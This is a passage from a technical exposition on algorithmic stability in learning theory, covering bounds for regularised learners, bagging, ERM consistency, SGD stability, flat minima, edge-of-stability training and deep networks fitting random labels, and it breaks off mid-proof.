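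Deleting example i removes its term from F, and we call the result Fᵢ. Let w minimise F and v minimise Fᵢ, and let D be the distance between w and v.

1. Consider the point a fraction t of the way from w to v. There, the penalty lies exactly λt(1 − t)D² below the straight line joining its values at w and v. The average loss is convex, so it lies on or below its own line. F is therefore at least λt(1 − t)D² below the line joining F(w) and F(v).
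2. F is nowhere lower than F(w), so t(F(v) − F(w)) ≥ λt(1 − t)D². Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives F(v) − F(w) ≥ λD². In the same way, Fᵢ(w) − Fᵢ(v) ≥ λD².
3. Add the two inequalities. F and Fᵢ differ only in the term for example i, so everything else cancels. What remains is that the loss of v on example i minus the loss of w on it, divided by n, is at least 2λD².
4. That difference in loss is at most GD. So GD/n ≥ 2λD², which gives D ≤ G/(2λn).
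5. The loss on any test example changes by at most GD, so β ≤ G²/(2λn).

With G = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, β is at most 0.005. The bound cannot be improved in general, because when the loss is linear in w with slope G, deleting an example moves w by exactly G/(2λn). The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights, so it also covers kernels with infinitely many coordinates.

Fᵢ still divides the remaining losses by n. If the learner instead averages over the n − 1 remaining examples and keeps the same λ, the losses get slightly more weight relative to the penalty, and the bound roughly doubles. Replacing an example rather than removing it also doubles the original bound, to G²/(λn), which is 0.01 here.

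Bousquet and Elisseeff apply the result to regularised least squares and to the soft-margin SVM, which minimises the average hinge loss plus λ‖w‖² and can therefore misclassify some training examples. Their proof requires a penalty on every weight. They leave open whether it extends to the usual SVM, which has an unpenalised bias term that can shift its hyperplane away from the origin.

### Balancing fit and stability

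A larger λ makes the learner more stable, but it also pulls w towards zero and away from the best fit. To compare the two effects, let u be the best weight vector of length at most B.

1. Since w minimises F, its training error is at most the training error of u plus λB².
2. The vector u does not depend on the sample, so its expected training error equals its test error.
3. By the exchange identity, the expected gap between the test and training error of w is at most G²/(λn), the limit on the change from replacing one example.

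Therefore

expected test error of w ≤ test error of u + λB² + G²/(λn)

For G = B = 1 and n = 10,000, the two extra terms are:

| λ | Limit on β | Cost in fit, λB² | Limit on the gap, G²/(λn) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |

The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, at λ = G/(B√n), where it is 2GB/√n. The bound on β is then GB/(2√n), which is of order 1/√n rather than 1/n. Bousquet and Elisseeff's high-probability theorem is uninformative at that rate, so the later improvements to it matter for regularised learners.

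As λ goes to zero, the bound on β grows without limit. Models that fit the training data exactly can still differ in stability. Among kernel models with zero training error, the one with the smallest norm minimises a bound on a form of leave-one-out stability (Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio, 2022, *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution maximizes stability*). Stopping an optimiser early can also limit sensitivity without an explicit penalty.

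### Bagging

Leo Breiman proposed bagging in 1996 as a way to stabilise any learner. It draws many random subsets of the training set, or "bags", trains the same base learner on each one and averages the predictions. Let p be the probability that a bag contains a given example. If each bag holds half the data, p = 1/2. In Breiman's original version, a bag consists of n draws with replacement, so an example can appear more than once, and p is about 0.63.

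Suppose there are so many bags that the random choice of bags no longer matters, and let p be the fraction that contain example i. The original prediction is p times the average over those bags plus (1 − p) times the average over the others. Deleting example i leaves only the second average. If predictions lie between 0 and 1, the deletion changes the prediction by at most p, which is 0.5 when each bag holds half the examples.

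The limit is lower if the base learner is stable. Evgeniou and colleagues showed that averaging over bags of r examples gives a stability of r/n times the base learner's stability on r examples. For a regularised learner with fixed λ, that product is (r/n) × G²/(2λr) = G²/(2λn), the same as for one model trained on all the data. The bound therefore gives no reason to bag such a learner. In their experiments with carefully tuned SVMs, bagging made little difference to accuracy. On one heart-disease dataset, the test error was 15.4% for a single SVM and 15.9% for an average of 30.

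Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved a much stronger result for unstable base learners. It assumes only that predictions lie between 0 and 1. For every training set and every test input, the root mean square of the n changes in the prediction, one for each deleted example, is at most

√(p / (4(n − 1)(1 − p)))

With half-size bags and n = 10,000, this is 0.005. Some examples may have more influence, but at most about 1% of all examples can change the prediction by more than 0.05.

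The proof is shortest when each example enters each bag independently with probability p.

1. Fix the training set and the test input, so that only the choice of bag is random. Let Y be the base learner's prediction after training on a random bag. Since Y lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4.
2. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the bag contains example i and 0 if it does not. The variance of Xᵢ is p(1 − p). Deleting example i changes the bagged prediction from the average of Y over all bags to its average over bags with Xᵢ = 0. A short calculation shows that this change is the covariance of Y and Xᵢ divided by 1 − p.
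3. The Xᵢ are independent of each other, so the squares of their correlations with Y add up to at most 1. The squared covariances therefore add up to at most p(1 − p)/4.
4. Dividing by (1 − p)² shows that the squared changes add up to at most p/(4(1 − p)), and their average is at most p/(4n(1 − p)).

A single bounded prediction cannot depend strongly on each of many examples. Soloff and colleagues also construct a base learner for which the bagged prediction is as sensitive as the theorem allows, up to a constant factor. Earlier results gave an average change of order 1/√n only for bags of about √n examples, or 100 out of 10,000. The new theorem gives the same rate for bags of half the examples, or 5,000 out of 10,000, which usually produce much more accurate models.

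With a finite number of bags, B, the random choice of bags can add up to √(2π/B) to the average change, which is 0.25 for 100 bags and 0.025 for 10,000. Guaranteeing the full rate therefore requires on the order of n bags, a number Soloff and colleagues call unrealistic in practice.

In simulations with 500 examples, logistic regression with 200 input variables and deep decision trees were both highly unstable, and bagging made them stable. With 1,000 examples, logistic regression was about as stable without bagging as with it.

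One could instead test whether a learner is stable before using it. A 2023 theorem of Kim and Barber, cited by Soloff and colleagues, severely limits tests that can only run the learner and observe its predictions. Suppose a learner counts as stable if at most 5% of deletions have a large effect, and an unstable learner may pass the test at most 5% of the time. If the test has only as many examples as the learner trains on, a stable learner passes at most 5.3% of the time.

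### Bagging and training error

Soloff and colleagues' theorem fixes the test input before averaging over which training example is deleted, so it implies hypothesis stability, which does not limit the gap between training and test error. To limit that gap, the loss on a training example must change little when that example is deleted, and bagging does not ensure this.

*Stability Results in Learning Theory* (Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio, 2005) describes a learner that outputs 1 on the inputs in its training set and 0 on all others. Suppose that every true label is 1, no input occurs twice, and the loss is the distance between prediction and label. If each bag contains half of the training examples, the bagged learner outputs 0 on every new input and 0.5 on every training input, because half of the bags contain that input. Its training error is 0.5 and its test error is 1, however large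 n is.

Deleting an example changes the prediction at a fixed input only if the example has that input, so at most one of the n deletions changes it, as the theorem requires. But each example has a large effect on the prediction for its own input. The leave-one-out error correctly estimates the test error here because the learner outputs 0 on each left-out input.

Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem for hypothesis stability limits how far a bagged learner's test error can exceed its leave-one-out error. If the loss changes no faster than the prediction and each bag is half the size of the training set, then with 95% probability the excess is at most 0.55 for 10,000 examples and 0.17 for a million. This limit shrinks only as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of training examples.

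### Stability as a necessary condition for ERM

These results show that stability is enough for a small gap between an error estimate and the test error. The converse question is whether a learner must be stable to succeed. A learner is consistent if its expected test error approaches that of the best model in the class as n grows. Unless stated otherwise, this must hold for every distribution, at a rate that does not depend on the distribution.

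Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2002) proved that ERM is consistent if and only if it satisfies a form of leave-one-out stability. This condition requires the expected change in a training example's loss, when the learner is retrained without that example, to go to zero. For ERM, removing an example never lowers its loss, so the changes cannot cancel in the expectation. Rakhlin and colleagues give a short proof that controlling the average gap is enough.

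1. Let f be the best model in the class. ERM's choice has no higher a training error and no lower a test error than f, so its gap is at least as large.
2. The model f does not depend on the sample, so by Hoeffding's inequality its gap is rarely far below zero. The same is then true for the chosen model.
3. A quantity that is rarely far below zero, and whose average goes to zero, is also rarely far above zero.

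The exchange identity implies that training error is a reliable estimate of test error for ERM exactly when the average rise in loss from replacing a training example goes to zero. ERM is then also consistent, because its expected test error is at most the test error of f plus the average gap between test and training error.

Conversely, a learner can be consistent on a particular distribution without being stable on it. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which a model is a finite set of numbers between 0 and 1, and its loss is 1 on any number outside the set. If the data come from a continuous distribution, every model has a test error of 1, so every learner is consistent. Yet an ERM learner can return the training set, which has a training error of zero, so its test error exceeds its training error by 1.

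Requiring consistency for every distribution excludes this case. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the 2002 argument also assumed that learning is possible only when uniform convergence holds. This is true for classification, where learnability and uniform convergence are both equivalent to a finite VC dimension. Stability therefore characterised learning only for problems where uniform convergence already did.

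### Learning without uniform convergence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues studied a more general setting, introduced by Vapnik, in which data need not have labels. This setting includes clustering, density estimation and the minimisation of random convex functions. They found a convex problem in which uniform convergence and ERM both fail but a regularised learner succeeds.

The task is to estimate the centre of a distribution when some coordinates of each data point are missing. A model is a vector h of length at most 1. Its loss is its distance from the data point, measured only over the coordinates that are present. This loss is convex, with Lipschitz constant G = 1. Suppose every data point is at the origin and each coordinate is missing independently with probability one half. The best model is then the zero vector, with zero loss.

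Any given coordinate is missing from all n data points with probability 1/2ⁿ. If there are more than 2ⁿ coordinates, the chance that at least one is missing from every data point is more than 63%. For ten data points, 1,025 coordinates are enough. A vector with a 1 in the missing coordinate and 0 elsewhere has zero training error but a test error of one half, because half of all new data points include that coordinate. With infinitely many coordinates, such a vector exists for every sample size, so uniform convergence fails.

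An ERM learner could still choose the zero vector. To rule this out, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add to the loss a small term that pulls every coordinate towards 1. The term adds only 0.01 to the loss of the zero vector. If a coordinate is missing from every training example, this term is the only part of the loss that depends on it. The ERM solution is now unique, and its test error is at least one half for every sample size.

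The regularised learner avoids this failure because its analysis requires only a convex loss with a limited slope. With λ of order 1/√n, its expected test error is within about 2/√n of the best possible, which is 0.02 for 10,000 data points. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a somewhat larger λ to bound the gap between the learner's test error and the best possible with probability 1 − δ. For 10,000 data points and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.18.

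The penalty doesn't restore uniform convergence. It adds the same amount to a model's training and test objectives, so the vector with a 1 in the missing coordinate still has a gap of one half between them. Limiting the length of h instead of adding the penalty would not work. If the centre is at the origin, the limit must shrink to zero to exclude bad vectors, but if the centre is at distance 1, the limit must approach 1.

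A small λ works in both cases. Suppose the centre is at distance 1 along a single coordinate. Moving h there reduces the average loss by about one half and, with λ = 0.01, adds a penalty of only 0.01. Moving h along a coordinate that is always missing adds to the penalty without reducing the average loss.

### Every learnable problem has a stable learner

A problem is learnable if some learner is consistent for it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a problem is learnable exactly when it has a stable learner that nearly minimises training error, meaning its expected training error exceeds the minimum by an amount that goes to zero.

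Their definition of stability averages the change in loss over the n positions in the training set, but takes the maximum over training sets, replacement examples and test examples. The replacement can be the test example, so this definition controls the gap between training and test error. The bagged learner that outputs 0.5 on its training inputs doesn't satisfy it.

One direction of the proof reuses the argument for regularisation. If the expected training error is within a of the minimum and the expected gap between training and test error is at most b, the expected test error is within a + b of the best possible. The other direction constructs a stable learner from any consistent one.

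1. Train the consistent learner on only the first √n examples and ignore the rest. Replacing an ignored example has no effect. For losses between 0 and 1, the average change over all n positions is therefore at most √n/n = 1/√n.
2. The new learner is still consistent, because √n grows with n.
3. Nearly all of the training set consists of examples that the new learner ignored, and these act as test examples. Its training error is therefore close to its test error, which is close to the best possible.
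4. It remains to show that no model has a training error far below the best possible test error. Treat the training set itself as a distribution and draw a small random sample from it. Since the original learner is consistent for every distribution, training it on this sample gives a model whose average loss on the training set is close to the minimum. But the small sample is also a sample from the true distribution, so the same model has a test error close to the best possible. The rest of the training set acts as a test set for it, so its two errors are close to each other.

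With 10,000 examples, this construction uses only 100. The theorem's guarantee on training error is even weaker, because it depends on how well the original learner does with n^(1/4) examples, which here is only ten.

Averaging over all subsets of √n examples, instead of using the first √n, strengthens the result to uniform stability. By the argument for bagging, replacing any one example changes the average loss by at most 1/√n. For the 0–1 loss, the learner must pick one of the resulting models at random, and its loss is the expected loss over that choice. If such randomised learners are allowed, a problem is learnable exactly when some uniformly stable learner nearly minimises training error on every data set.

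Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also describe a single method that solves every learnable problem. It searches all possible learners for the one that minimises the sum of its worst excess training error and its worst sensitivity to one example. They call the method completely infeasible, but it resembles regularisation, with instability as the penalty.

### What the equivalence does not imply

By the theorem, every learnable problem has a stable learner, but other successful learners for the same problem may be unstable. Suppose a model is again a finite set of numbers between 0 and 1, but now its loss is 1 on numbers inside the set, so the empty set is the best model. Consider a learner that returns the empty set if its training set contains a repeated number, and otherwise returns the training set itself.

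If the distribution is continuous, the learner returns its training set, which has zero probability of containing a new example, so the test error is zero and the training error is 1. Deleting an example reduces the loss on it from 1 to 0, the largest possible change. If the distribution is discrete, either the training set contains a repeat or, with high probability, the numbers in it have a small total probability. The learner is therefore consistent for every distribution, though it is unstable and its training error can reach 1.

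Stability does not imply accuracy either. A learner that always returns the same model has β = 0, but its training and test error may both be high. A regularised learner approaches this case as λ grows, since the penalty forces w towards zero.

Each of three desirable properties can occur without the other two:

| Learner | Nearly minimises training error | Small gap | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
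| Always returns the same model | no | yes | no |
| ERM in the problem with missing coordinates | yes | no | no |
| Returns its training set unless a number repeats | no | no | yes |

For a learnable problem, however, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that any two of these properties imply the third.

Even a learner with all three properties can sometimes fail badly. In another of their examples, ERM is consistent and its average sensitivity is of order 1/√n, but with a probability of the same order it returns a model whose error exceeds the best possible by 1. Splitting the data into several parts avoids this problem. The learner trains a separate model on each part but one, then uses the last part to choose the best model. However, each model then has fewer training examples.

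In classification with a finite VC dimension, a learner that is consistent for every distribution must also have a small gap and nearly minimise training error, but it need not be uniformly stable. For example, the threshold learner whose cut-off depends on the average of all its inputs is accurate but not uniformly stable.

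## Gradient descent: stability from limited training

The bound for regularised learners applies to the exact minimiser of a penalised training error, but most large models come from an optimiser that takes a limited number of small steps. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved that limiting training in this way can make a learner stable even without a penalty. If each example contributes only a few small steps, replacing one example cannot change the model much.

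### Two runs with the same random choices

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks one training example at a time and moves the weights a short way downhill on that example's loss:

new w = w − η × (gradient of the loss on the chosen example)

Here η is the step size, and n steps make one pass through the data. The proof covers both versions that pick an example at random at every step and versions that shuffle the examples once and cycle through them.

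Suppose we run SGD on two training sets that differ only in example i, with the same starting weights and random choices. Let D be the distance between the two weight vectors, and let G be an upper bound on the slope of the loss.

1. With probability 1/n, a step uses example i. Each model then moves by at most ηG, so D grows by at most 2ηG.
2. Otherwise, both models take a step on the same example. If the loss is convex and smooth and η is small enough, D does not grow.
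3. The expected growth per step is therefore at most 2ηG/n. D starts at zero, so after the last step its expected value is at most 2G/n times the sum of the step sizes.
4. The loss on any test example changes by at most GD. Writing Ση for the sum of the step sizes,

β ≤ (2G²/n) × Ση

where β limits the expected change in loss over SGD's random choices. By the exchange identity, the expected gap between test and training error is also at most β.

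Step 2 is easiest to check with a single weight. Let a be the difference between the two models' gradients divided by the difference between their weights, which is the average curvature of the loss between them. A shared step multiplies D by |1 − ηa|. A loss is smooth if the size of its curvature never exceeds some constant s. If the loss is both convex and smooth, a lies between 0 and s, so the factor is at most 1 when η ≤ 2/s. A standard inequality extends this to any number of weights.

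| Curvature between the two models | Effect of a shared step on their distance |
|---|---|
| Between −s and 0 | can grow, by a factor of up to 1 + ηs |
| Between 0 and 2/η | does not grow |
| Above 2/η | grows, by a factor of ηa − 1 |

### What the convex bound measures

Suppose G = 1, η = 0.01 and n = 50,000. Over one pass the step sizes add up to 500, so β is at most 0.02. After a hundred passes the bound is 2, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1 because such a loss can't change by more than 1.

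A lookup table trained by SGD shows how the true gap compares with the bound. The model has one weight for every possible input, starting at 0, and its prediction for an input is that input's weight. Suppose that every label is 1, no input occurs twice and the loss is half the squared error. This loss is convex with s = 1 and G = 1. Each pass moves the weight of every training input 1% of the remaining distance to 1, and all other weights stay at 0.

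| Passes | Training loss | Test loss | Gap | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.409 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.067 | 0.5 | 0.433 | 2 |

After one pass, the gap is small because the table has learned almost nothing. Hardt and colleagues therefore claim only that the model will generalise if SGD fits the training data in a reasonable number of steps.

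To see how much training the bound allows, they add a classical limit on how far SGD's training error is from the minimum. They use the average of the weights over all steps, which halves the stability bound. Let B be the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. With the best constant step size, the expected test error after T steps exceeds the expected minimum training error by at most

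(BG/√n) × √((n + 2T)/T)

For B = G = 1 and n = 50,000, the bound is 0.0077 after one pass and falls towards 0.0063 with more passes. The classical analysis of a single pass gives 0.0045, but it does not apply once SGD reuses an example. The best step size is 0.0026 for one pass and 0.00003 for a hundred, so the sum of the step sizes rises only from 129 to 158. The number of passes therefore matters much less than this sum.

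If the curvature is always at least some positive number μ, a shared step with η ≤ 1/s brings the models closer, so the effect of the differing example fades. Then β is at most 2G²/(μn), however long training runs. A penalty of λ‖w‖² gives μ = 2λ, so the bound becomes G²/(λn), the same form as the bound for the exact minimiser.

### Non-convex losses

The training loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so the curvature between the models can be negative, and a shared step can multiply D by up to 1 + ηs. With s = 1 and η = 0.01, this bound compounds to about 10^216 over one pass through 50,000 examples.

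Hardt and colleagues limit this growth by assuming that the step size at step t is at most c/t. They also use the fact that the two runs are identical until SGD first picks the differing example.

1. Choose a step number t₀ of at most n. The probability that SGD uses the differing example in its first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. If it does, the losses of the two models still differ by at most 1.
2. If it does not, D is zero after t₀ steps. From then on, step t adds at most 2cG/(tn) to the expected distance.
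3. The later shared steps multiply this addition by at most (T/t)^q, where q = sc and T is the total number of steps. With q = 1 and T = 5 million, a difference that arises at step 100 can grow 50,000-fold, but one that arises at step 50,000 can grow only 100-fold.
4. Adding up these contributions gives a limit on the change in loss of about t₀/n + (2G²/(sn)) × (T/t₀)^q. A larger t₀ raises the first term and lowers the second.

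With the best t₀, the result is

β ≤ (1 + 1/q)/(n − 1) × (2cG²)^(1/(q+1)) × T^(q/(q+1))

The bound grows more slowly than T, but the exponent depends heavily on q. For G = c = 1 and n = 50,000:

| Smoothness s | After 1 pass | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.44 | above 1 |

The step-size condition severely limits training. If step t has size 1/t, the first 100 step sizes add up to 5.2, while all the step sizes from the second pass through the hundredth add up to only 4.6.

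Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all n examples at every step, so the differing example affects training from the start. Hardt and colleagues point out that the method is not uniformly stable for non-convex losses. If the starting weights lie on a ridge of the loss surface, a tiny difference in the first step can send the two models into different valleys.

Some common techniques improve the constants in these bounds. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient above a set length, which limits G. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, subtracts its rate from s.

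### The 2015 experiments

Hardt and colleagues also measured the distance between pairs of neural networks. They removed one random example from a training set, then made a copy of the remaining set in which the removed example replaced another. They trained one network on each set, using the same random seed. They used small convolutional networks for the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10, the larger AlexNet for ImageNet, and a recurrent network for a text of 929,000 words.

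Halving the step size roughly halved the gap between test and training error. When two networks were trained on data that differed in one example, the distance between their weights grew more slowly than the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. This distance tended to rise and fall with the gap. The networks moved much further apart when the differing example came at the start of each pass through ImageNet than when it came at the end. Network size affected the gap less than step size did.

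These results support the general account that the models stay close because the steps are short and the training runs first differ late. They do not confirm the non-convex theorem, which gives no bound for the constant step sizes used in the CIFAR-10 runs.

### Losses with a kink

The convex proof also fails for the hinge loss, whose slope jumps where the loss reaches zero. A simpler example is the loss |w| for a single weight w, whose slope jumps at w = 0. Suppose the two models have weights 0.001 and −0.001. If both take a gradient step of size 0.01 on this loss, their weights become −0.009 and 0.009, and the distance between them grows ninefold.

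Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, showed that this growth is limited. For any convex loss, the difference between the two gradients never points in a direction that directly drives the models apart. At worst it is at right angles to the line between them, and then Pythagoras' theorem applies: D² grows by at most (2ηG)² per shared step. After T steps, shared steps alone give a distance of at most 2ηG√T. Adding the effect of the differing example, the expected distance is at most

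2ηG√T + 4ηGT/n

For G = 1, η = 0.01 and one pass over 50,000 examples, this bound is 4.5, while the smooth bound is 0.02. The usual step size for a single pass is of order 1/√n, which makes the first term a constant, so more data does not reduce it. Bassily and colleagues also constructed losses with many coordinates for which SGD is as unstable as the bound allows, up to a constant factor.

Smaller steps and longer training solve the problem. For n = 10,000 and weights within distance 1 of the origin, 100 million steps of size 0.00000025 give an expected test error within 0.04 of the best possible. For SGD, that is 10,000 passes over the data. Bassily and colleagues prove that their bound cannot give the optimal rate with fewer than order n² steps.

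Yet a single pass of SGD with the usual step size already achieves the optimal rate. Each example is new to SGD when it is used, so the online-to-batch argument applies and no stability argument is needed. However, *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) cites several constructions of non-smooth convex problems in which reusing the data, through multi-pass SGD or full-batch gradient descent, leads to poor generalisation.

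Rounding can have a similar effect when the loss is smooth, because two nearby numbers may round to different values. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) considers weights restricted to evenly spaced values. With more than one weight, SGD's sensitivity can grow like T² during the first pass, whereas in exact arithmetic its upper bound grows like T.

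### Using the training loss instead of the largest slope

The bounds so far use G, the largest slope anywhere. For squared error with unrestricted weights, G is infinite, and for deep networks it can be extremely large. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lei and Ying, 2020) replaces G with a quantity that falls during training.

A smooth loss that is never negative must be nearly flat wherever it is nearly zero, since otherwise a step downhill would take it below zero. More precisely, the squared length of its gradient is at most 2s times the loss. With s = 1, the gradient's length is at most 0.2 when the loss is 0.02, and at most 0.02 when the loss is 0.0002.

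When the two runs reach the differing example, each model takes a step on an example from its own training set. If both models fit their training sets well, both steps are short. Averaging over random data and over the position of the differing example, Lei and Ying show that for convex losses the expected distance is at most

(2/n) × sum over steps of η × E[√(2s × training loss)]

This is the earlier bound on D with the square root in place of G. It applies to an average over data sets instead of the worst case, which is enough to bound the expected gap.

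The improvement is largest when some model has zero loss on all data. SGD with a constant step size and about n steps then reaches an expected test error of order 1/n, while the bound that uses G gives 1/√n at best. With 50,000 examples and constants of 1, these values are 0.00002 and 0.0045.

But a low training loss doesn't guarantee a small gap. For the lookup table, the new bound on the distance levels off at about 2 instead of growing with every pass, but the gap still approaches one half. The refinement also doesn't remove the difficulty with non-convex losses, because Lei and Ying's version for that case still multiplies the distance by 1 + ηs at each shared step.

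Convexity can be relaxed in another way, by requiring it only of the average loss over the training set and not of the loss on each example. With about n steps of size order 1/√n, the expected test error is still within order 1/√n of the best possible.

### Larger steps for homogeneous networks

The growth factors in the non-convex proof multiply to about exp(s × Ση). To keep this product from growing exponentially with T, the sum of the step sizes must grow only like ln T, so the step sizes must shrink like 1/t. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) shows in an experiment on CIFAR-10 that a network trained with such step sizes learns more slowly and ends up less accurate than one trained with step sizes that shrink like 1/√t.

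They prove a bound for steps of order 1/√t when the network is homogeneous. A network is homogeneous of degree H if multiplying all its weights by a positive number k multiplies its output by k^H. For example, H = 3 for a three-layer network with no constant terms in which each unit outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. Rescaling the weights this way never changes the sign of the output, so only the direction of the weight vector matters for classification.

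For H = 3, a step of size η changes the direction of the weights as much as a step of size η‖w‖ would if the weights had length 1. If ‖w‖ shrinks like 1/√t, steps of size 1/√t act like steps of size 1/t. At iteration 10,000, for instance, the step size and ‖w‖ are both 0.01, so the effective step size is 0.0001.

The weights shrink because Ma and colleagues use an unusual loss, which is zero for a correct prediction and equals the size of the output for a wrong one. Each mistake pulls the weights towards zero. To keep the weights shrinking, they assume that the labels are noisy and that the training loss, with the weights rescaled to length 1, never falls below half the lowest achievable test loss. This excludes networks that fit their training data perfectly. Some condition like this is unavoidable, because below that level the gap between test and training loss is at least half the lowest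 achievable test loss.

The theorem also allows few passes over the data when its constants are large. In one case the paper uses to check the conditions, the number of steps must stay below about n^(1 + 1/34) at best. For 50,000 training examples, that is roughly 1.4 passes, ignoring constant factors.

### Gauss–Newton training

Some optimisers rescale each step according to how strongly the network's output depends on each combination of weights. The Gauss–Newton method does this with a matrix built from the gradients of the output. This matrix depends on the data, so changing one example can alter even the steps that don't use that example.

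Cayci (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models*, bounds this effect for a version that accumulates the matrix over all steps so far. The method also adds a constant, the damping, to the matrix to prevent very long steps. More damping makes the method more stable but leaves a larger training error.

The proof requires smooth activation functions and weights that stay close to their initial values. It also requires the gradients of the output on different training examples to remain clearly distinguishable. Cayci notes that this holds for networks whose width is at least of order n² ln n, given suitable inputs. For 50,000 examples that is about 27 billion units per layer, if the constant is 1.

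### Flat minima

Another common explanation for good generalisation is that SGD finds flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. Schliserman and colleagues tested this idea in smooth convex problems that some model fits perfectly. They counted a minimum as flat only if the training loss is zero everywhere within a fixed distance of it.

Even so, they constructed a problem in which a flat minimum has a high test error that does not shrink with more data, while a sharp minimum with the same training loss generalises as well as possible. This can happen because flatness concerns changes to the weights on fixed data, and generalisation depends on what happens when the data change.

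They also analysed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method designed to find flat minima. At each step, SAM first moves a distance r uphill, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. Their stability bound for SAM contains a term of order η²r²T that the bound for ordinary gradient descent does not. They prove that the test error can be this large. With a step size of η = 1/√T and a fixed r, the term does not shrink however long SAM trains, even though the training error goes to zero.

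The extra term has the same form as the squared distance for losses with a kink, with r in place of G. The uphill move always has length r, however small the gradient is, so two models with tiny but opposite gradients make very different moves.

These constructions show that flatness isn't sufficient to explain generalisation, since flat minima can generalise badly even in convex problems where ordinary SGD succeeds. They are worst cases, though, and don't show that flat minima of neural networks generalise badly.

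### The edge of stability

Even the condition that η be at most 2/s often fails for neural networks. The sharpness of a training loss is its largest curvature in any direction. For a loss with constant curvature a, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by |1 − ηa|. With η = 0.01, a step halves the distance if the curvature is 150, but if it is 210, the step overshoots so far that the weights end up 10% further away on the other side. The distance grows whenever the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 200 here.

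*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports full-batch training of three kinds of network at a range of step sizes η. In each case the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. The training loss moved up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reproduces this behaviour in a simple function and explains why the final sharpness is just below 2/η.

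Choosing a smaller step therefore doesn't necessarily restore the condition. With η = 0.001, the threshold is 2,000, and the sharpness tends to rise to that level instead. The coupling proof requires the curvature limit to hold for every example's loss. If the curvature of the average training loss exceeds the limit in some direction, the curvature of at least one example's loss does too.

Large steps can also be useful. *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (2026) describes unstable optimisation as ubiquitous in practice, and cites work in which occasional large steps speed up convergence even on smooth convex problems. Many optimisers also use momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the next one. Hardt and colleagues suspected that momentum might speed up training but worsen generalisation, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is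 Algorithmically Stable* (2026) has since studied that question.

"Stability" here means that the optimiser settles on one fixed training set, whereas the stability in generalisation bounds compares two training sets. Either can occur without the other. The lookup table's weights approach their targets without overshooting, but after a hundred passes the loss on a training example depends heavily on whether that example was in the training set. Conversely, if every example's loss includes the same term in one extra weight, with curvature 210, and that weight has no effect on predictions, then with η = 0.01 the weight oscillates ever more widely. It does so identically on both training sets, so the oscillation doesn't make the learner more sensitive to replacing an example.

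Training at the edge of stability thus invalidates the step of the proof in which shared examples keep the two models close together, but this does not show that the resulting network is sensitive to its data. Zhao notes that uniform stability may be too strong a condition for large non-convex models.

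## Deep networks: why the bounds are loose or empty

The gradient-descent bound for non-convex losses is useful only for a few passes through the data, but image networks usually train for many. A better proof could not extend it to long training, because an experiment from 2016 showed that ordinary networks trained for many passes are not uniformly stable. The same experiment showed that bounds based on the VC dimension are useless for these networks.

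### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random class and trained the same networks again, with the same optimiser and settings. These are the results without weight decay or other explicit regularisation:

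| Network | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers, fully connected | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

All four networks had zero training error on the true labels. They also fitted random labels almost perfectly, although no method can beat guessing on the test set in that case, which gives an error of 90%. They fitted images of pure noise too. Test error rose steadily as the share of random labels increased. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

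Explicit regularisation made little difference. Weight decay and random cropping together reduced Inception's test error on the true labels from 14.3% to 11.0%. With weight decay alone, Inception could still fit the random labels, although AlexNet could not.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that researchers had long known that networks with more parameters than examples can generalise, and that this experiment sharpened the problem. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple network with 2n + D parameters can fit any labels on n different inputs with D coordinates each.

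1. Choose a direction in which the n inputs have n different positions, and number the inputs in that order. This takes D parameters.
2. Give the network n hidden units. Each outputs zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. Place the first threshold just below the first input, the second between the first and second inputs, and so on.
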